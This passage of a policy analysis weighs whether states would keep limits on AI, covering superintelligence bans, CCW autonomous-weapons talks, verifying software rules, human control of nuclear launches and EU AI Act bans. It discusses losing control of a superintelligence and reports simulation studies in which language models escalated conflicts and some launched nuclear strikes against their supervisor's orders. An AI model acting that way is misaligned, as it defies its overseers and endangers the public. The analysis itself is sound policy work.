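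States cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. International inspectors could watch Syria's declared chemicals leave the country, but nobody can show that every copy of a file has been deleted. Most of the older restrictions could survive a breach if the offender stopped, but a limit on AI capabilities might not, because one published model would give the forbidden ability to states that had complied and to states that had never joined.

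### The case for mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman start from the belief, held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, superintelligence would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to keep pace, and it would have to overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of the system during a sudden jump in its abilities, and a system that could defeat a great power's army could also threaten the state that built it. Even if the builders kept control, a few of them would hold enormous power over their own country.

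On one analysis, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma a state faces depends on how dangerous its government thinks winning would be. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, winning alone is worth 6 if the state keeps control of the system, and losing control is worth nothing. The state then does better on average with mutual restraint than by winning alone if the chance of losing control is above one in three.

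| The state's choice | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain itself | 4 | 0 |
| Race, expecting a one-in-six chance of losing control | 5 | 1 |
| Race, expecting a one-in-two chance of losing control | 3 | 1 |

At one in six, racing is better for the state whether or not the rival races, so no promise from the rival would help. At one in two, the state should restrain itself if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. The state's best choice starts to depend on the rival at one in three, where winning alone is worth no more than restraint.

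*The Tragedy of Productivity* reaches a gloomier conclusion by assuming different payoffs. It treats AI development as a contest in which racing is always the better choice, provided certain conditions on the payoffs hold. Its index of the severity of such problems ranks AI governance above climate change and nuclear weapons, though the scores are the author's own judgements. The paper also shows that restraint can last if the parties interact repeatedly and can detect and punish cheating. A decisive advantage from cheating would undermine that solution, because the cheater might win before anyone could punish it.

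Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They show that people who believe AI would give one state a decisive advantage should fear the race to build it, but this argument doesn't apply to people who expect AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually. A government that expects gradual gains has less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project and more reason to worry that a ban would also cover useful systems.

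The Chemical Weapons Convention gives drafters of a capability limit some support, because it shows that states can keep a very broad ban if the ban depends on purpose and inspectors can ask what a plant is for. It also treats precursors more sensibly than the Sanders-Casar bill does. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and some pen inks. The convention lets factories make it but requires states to declare larger quantities and accept inspections. An AI treaty could likewise allow systems that speed up research while requiring states to declare them and let inspectors examine how developers use them.

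The comparison with chemical weapons has limits. Chlorine does nothing until someone releases it, so whether it is a weapon depends on its owner's purpose. If a model might escape its owner's control, the owner's good intentions are not enough to make it safe. In addition, governments accepted the chemical ban after deciding that they had little use for gas.

### What governments would have to believe

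The three possible lines fare differently on the five conditions that favoured restraint in the past.

| Condition | No military AI | No AI that builds better AI | No superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little to give up? | No | No | Depends on what governments believe |
| Clear line? | No | No | Partly |
| Breaches visible? | No | No | Partly, if the project is huge |
| Few states needed? | No | Yes, for now | Yes, for now |
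| Reply feared? | Partly | Partly | Only if the breach shows in time |

Of these limits, a ban on superintelligence looks the most likely to be kept, mainly because no state would have to dismantle anything it already has. But governments would have to give up something many of them regard as a great prize. A Senate resolution of November 2025 calls for the United States to achieve and maintain "artificial intelligence dominance" (Congress Docket, *S.Res. 490*). According to BillTrack50, a bill of July 2025 would have made the Pentagon set up a committee on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals people at most mental work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

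Some people closer to the technology are more worried. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also asked for more oversight, which President Trump has resisted. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act. Their warnings matter, but governments decide whether to sign treaties, and executives might welcome rules that bind their competitors.

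Whether a ban held would depend mostly on whether each government believed that it could not reliably control a superintelligence, even if it built one first, and that its rival believed the same. Officials who expected to lose control would give up little by renouncing superintelligence. Believing that the rival expected this too would let each side trust the other to keep a ban that it could only partly verify. Governments would also need some confidence that a secret project would be discovered before it succeeded, and Forethought's scenario makes that harder to believe.

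An accident could produce the first belief faster than any argument, but it would do less to produce the second if only one government knew of it. A government alarmed by its own secret model would have a reason to warn its rival, but the warning would reveal how far its programme had advanced, and the rival might suspect a trick to slow its own work.

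## Would states keep a ban on particular uses of AI?

States would probably keep a promise that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders have little desire to hand that decision to a machine. They would be much less likely to keep a ban on weapons that choose and attack people without human control, because armies increasingly want such weapons and an enemy can hardly tell them from weapons that a soldier steers.

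The phrase "use ban" can mean a ban on a weapon, such as a drone that picks human targets by itself, or a rule on use, which would limit where, when or against what armies may use autonomous weapons. In the historical count, most bans on a weapon succeeded, but no rule on targets and methods fully succeeded. Many governments now want both kinds in one agreement. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations and the ICRC want to forbid weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention, the mine treaty and several CCW protocols already combine the two.

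With autonomous weapons, a ban on the weapon is hard to separate from a rule on its use. A drone may need its operator's permission to fire in the morning and attack by itself in the afternoon, after someone changes a setting. Even if a treaty called its rule a ban on a weapon, soldiers would have to obey it during combat, as they do a rule on use. The good record of complete bans is therefore a weaker guide here than it first seems.

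### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the CCW, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Any of its 128 members can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be legally binding. The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that Washington had formally asked at least six governments to back its position. The following week, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*), Austria's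 delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

The United States argues that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, and it prefers voluntary guidelines. India and Turkey support that position, and Israel also opposes a treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new limits, that these weapons have large advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China supported developing rules within the CCW but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

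Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiation and a finished draft in 2027. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, instead suggested 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

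On 16 November, the first day of the CCW's review conference, Russia blocked the agenda. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the treaty's supporters then gave way in stages.

| When | What the proposed text offered |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
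| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiations on "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions disappeared |

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should bind them. According to JURIST, the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks the outcome leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over any binding rule. Both countries already had that veto, but treaty supporters gave up a great deal of wording without getting a commitment from either.

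Counts of support vary with the question. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries favour a binding agreement. At the conference itself, the group counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Only about a dozen states are opposed, but they include several whose weapons the treaty would most need to restrain. Scharre and Lamberth quote Crootof's view that a ban is hard to call successful if most states ratify it but the makers and users of the weapon do not.

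Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did with land mines. Løvold thinks they will now have to. South Africa, though it wants negotiations, warned against moving the subject elsewhere, and South Korea also wants to keep the major powers in the talks. As with the mine ban, states with a dangerous neighbour would probably stay out of a separate treaty or leave it.

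### What the ban would cover

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a soldier sets the type of target beforehand. In September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the agreed version depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had rejected wording about its purpose or primary function, according to a second United Nations transcript. On the chair's reading, a weapon that soldiers send against a particular formation differs from one that receives only a class of target, such as tanks, and chooses which of them to hit. The definition clearly covers the second weapon.

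Drafters made the opposite choice for lasers, where the test is what the designers intended. A test of capability is harder to evade, because a government cannot escape it by labelling a drone "anti-tank". But it covers far more equipment, including the guns that many warships use to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The definition only determines which weapons the rules apply to, so it does not forbid those guns. States can accept a broad definition if the rules that follow are weak.

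The December rules were weak in this sense. They forbade autonomous weapons that inevitably strike soldiers and civilians alike, that cause needless suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The law of war already forbids such weapons, so governments would have given up almost nothing by accepting the draft's ban. China has suggested an even emptier category. In a 2018 paper, it listed as one feature of an unacceptable weapon that nobody could switch it off once it had started, and no army would want such a weapon.

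States would give up much more under the ICRC's version. ICRC (2026) recommends forbidding systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a family car that soldiers have borrowed. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also wants to forbid weapons that target people "by design or in practice". Both versions also cover what soldiers do with a weapon, so each is partly a rule on use.

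Everyone at the talks agrees that people must have some control, but not on how much. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on the duration and area of an operation, the types of target and the number of attacks. Some participants had wanted the draft to keep earlier language on whether a weapon is predictable and traceable, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In September, Turkey stated for the record that the group's wording does not require constant direct human control at every stage.

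Human control is a matter of degree. If a computer proposes 600 targets during a soldier's ten-hour shift, the soldier has a minute to consider each one. If it proposes 3,600, the soldier has ten seconds. In both cases, a government could truthfully report that a person had approved every strike. The word "indiscriminate" in the air rules of 1923 had a similar weakness.

### Are lasers a good precedent?

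Human Rights Watch and other campaigners argue that the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers proves that states can ban a weapon before armies depend on it. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), by the lawyer Natalie Nunn, develops the argument by comparing all the CCW's protocols. Nunn finds that states did best when they banned one precise feature early, as they did with blinding lasers and with weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. They did worse with land mines, which armies already owned in large numbers. She recommends the same approach to autonomous weapons, with a ban on systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control and strict rules for the others. She also warns against delay, because engineers can map and clear a minefield, but methods of automated targeting spread through software and training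 and would be harder to remove from armies.

Crootof and Watts think the comparison fails because autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in value and clarity. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, judged that governments were unlikely to accept a ban soon, largely because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later, much of that uncertainty has gone, and what has been learned makes a ban less likely. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, writes that armies in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East have already used semi-autonomous weapons that rely on AI. The ICRC, which wants a ban, goes further in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and says that autonomous weapons are "already a reality". If so, governments have probably missed the moment when the laser precedent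 would have helped most.

Substitutes also matter for bans on uses of AI. An army that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle its enemies, and one that gave up autonomous drones could still fly drones by remote control. But the enemy can jam a remote-controlled drone's radio link, and its pilot can attack only one target at a time. Drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable avoid jamming, but the cable limits their range and can snag. Autonomy solves the problems of jamming and of attacking one target at a time, which is why engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine are working on software that finishes an attack after the link fails.

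On clarity, Bruun notes that autonomous weapons have no characteristic effect on the body that a treaty could forbid. Drafters would be regulating how people reach a decision, perhaps for the first time in arms control. A doctor can recognise a laser burn, but a drone's grenade causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the victim.

Bruun also observes that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons that states had shown no military interest in. Autonomous weapons would be much harder to ban, and the CCW has not yet banned them.

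### Checking a rule about software

Rivals cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous, because the difference is in its software. Scharre and Lamberth explain that inspections would only partly solve this, because a government could let foreign experts read the code in its weapons and then install different code after they left. A software update can reach thousands of weapons within hours, whereas building a forbidden missile takes months and a factory.

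Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell banned missiles from permitted ones by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent physical signature. Researchers are learning to trace how a model reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

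The Geneva talks have already run into this problem. The December draft called for states to conduct a new legal review after any change that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It also said that a weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. In September the French delegate listed both points among those missing from the agreed report, and the American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on how to review modified systems. Turkey added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. These disputes were about governments checking their own weapons, and states would find it far harder to accept opening their software to rivals.

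Scharre and Lamberth discuss four ways to make compliance easier to see.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspection | Experts examine the software and monitor it continuously for changes | It may expose a weapon's vulnerabilities to a rival, and the monitoring tools are immature |
| Limits on visible hardware | A ban on all small armed drones, autonomous or not | Armies would lose their piloted drones too |
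| Limits on outward behaviour | Rules for how uncrewed ships act near other vessels | An update can change the behaviour, and some uses have no outward sign |
| Limits on chips | Export controls on the specialised chips a weapon needs | Simple targeting software can run on cheap, common chips |

A ban on all small armed drones would be the easiest to check, because a grenade under a drone is visible and nobody would need to examine the software. Cold War negotiators took much the same approach to missiles. But both armies in Ukraine rely on small drones to find and kill soldiers, so this ban would require a much larger sacrifice. Soldiers can also turn a civilian drone into a weapon in an afternoon. Disarmament negotiators faced a similar problem with airliners in 1932.

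States would give up less under rules on outward behaviour, which would suit peacetime best. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships should act near one another, and each could see whether the other's captains complied. A similar agreement could cover uncrewed ships and aircraft without mentioning software. In war, breaches of a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only tanks and other military equipment would also leave some evidence, since investigators could ask why a drone had killed people on foot. The attacker could answer that a human pilot had chosen them. The Lieber Institute article suggests that weapons should keep logs of their actions. These would help an honest government rebut an accusation, but a dishonest one could alter its logs.

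### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, while Russia has resisted such language in international forums. The Lima statement was brief and set up no inspections, but it still took considerable diplomacy because Chinese officials often suspect that American proposals to reduce risk are attempts to hold China back.

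Few leaders, if any, seem to want to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Experiments with AI models give them another reason to keep it. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries in a simulation. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear weapons in a simulation against their supervisor's orders. Developers have released much stronger models since, but a government would need extraordinary confidence in a model to let it make this decision.

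The promise is easy to keep partly because it covers only the final decision. AI could still sort the warnings from satellites and radar, estimate whether an attack is real and recommend a reply, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. The Pentagon's plan to link its forces through a common network relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and one of the plan's five priorities is to integrate the network with nuclear command. Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not see whether a state was keeping a limit on AI's role in nuclear command.

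Fear of a surprise attack could make the promise harder to keep. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if a first strike killed the country's leaders, and it reportedly kept a small crew in the chain. A government that expected its rival to destroy its command within minutes might be tempted to remove such a crew. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their arsenals, so they are making choices about this technology now.

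Governments have agreed little on military AI since Lima, and on some points they have moved backwards. The United States voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats feared the 2025 resolution would lead to a global regime for governing AI. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible military use. At a summit in the same series in February 2026, neither signed the declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The two countries promised in Shenzhen this November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, which may offer another opening.

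### What Europe banned, and for whom

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, contains the best-known bans on particular uses of AI now in force. Since February 2025 it has forbidden, among other things, systems that score people's general behaviour and treat them badly for it, systems that guess employees' emotions at work, and building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet. It also forbids police to use live face recognition to identify people in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.

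The police rule matters because governments accepted it for their own police. But they took care to exclude from the act any AI system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. An army could build a face database that would be illegal for a company, and the act would not stop an intelligence service from scanning a crowd. The act's bans are therefore no evidence that states would restrain their armed forces.

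The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach to tear gas, allowing police to use it but banning its use in battle. European governments seem to have treated AI as a tool that soldiers and spies might badly need.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a system built for an army also serves the police, the act covers the police use. But EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a government that wanted to escape a ban might reclassify a police programme as a security one. Courts can resist this, a safeguard that arms control treaties rarely have.

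### How the restrictions compare

The table applies the five conditions that favoured restraint in the past. For the European bans, "fear of a reply" means fear of courts and fines, because no enemy is involved.

| Restriction | Little to give up? | Clear line? | Breaches visible? | Few states needed? | Reply feared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people without human control | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
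| Limits on other autonomous weapons | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| People decide on nuclear launches | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| European bans on civilian uses | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The rule "no machine may choose to kill a person" is almost as simple as "no gas", so it could be a focal point for states. But soldiers could not see when the enemy had broken it, because a platoon under attack from drones cannot tell whether anyone is flying them. Each army would probably suspect the other of breaking the rule and remove human control from its own drones. Cheap parts also let dozens of states and many armed groups build autonomous drones, so an agreement among the great powers would not be enough.

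Some limits on other autonomous weapons would be much harder for states to accept than others. A navy loses nothing by setting a warship's missile defences to fire only at missiles, but an army short of soldiers would lose a lot by confining its drones to a small area or a short time. States would probably keep the first limit and stretch the second, as air forces did with the rules on bombing.

The nuclear promise most resembles the ban on blinding lasers. In both cases, states have given up something they hardly want, and a breach would be hard to prove. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the promise restrained anyone. The promise may still be useful in a crisis, since a leader who believes that people control the other side's missiles has a little more reason to wait before launching.
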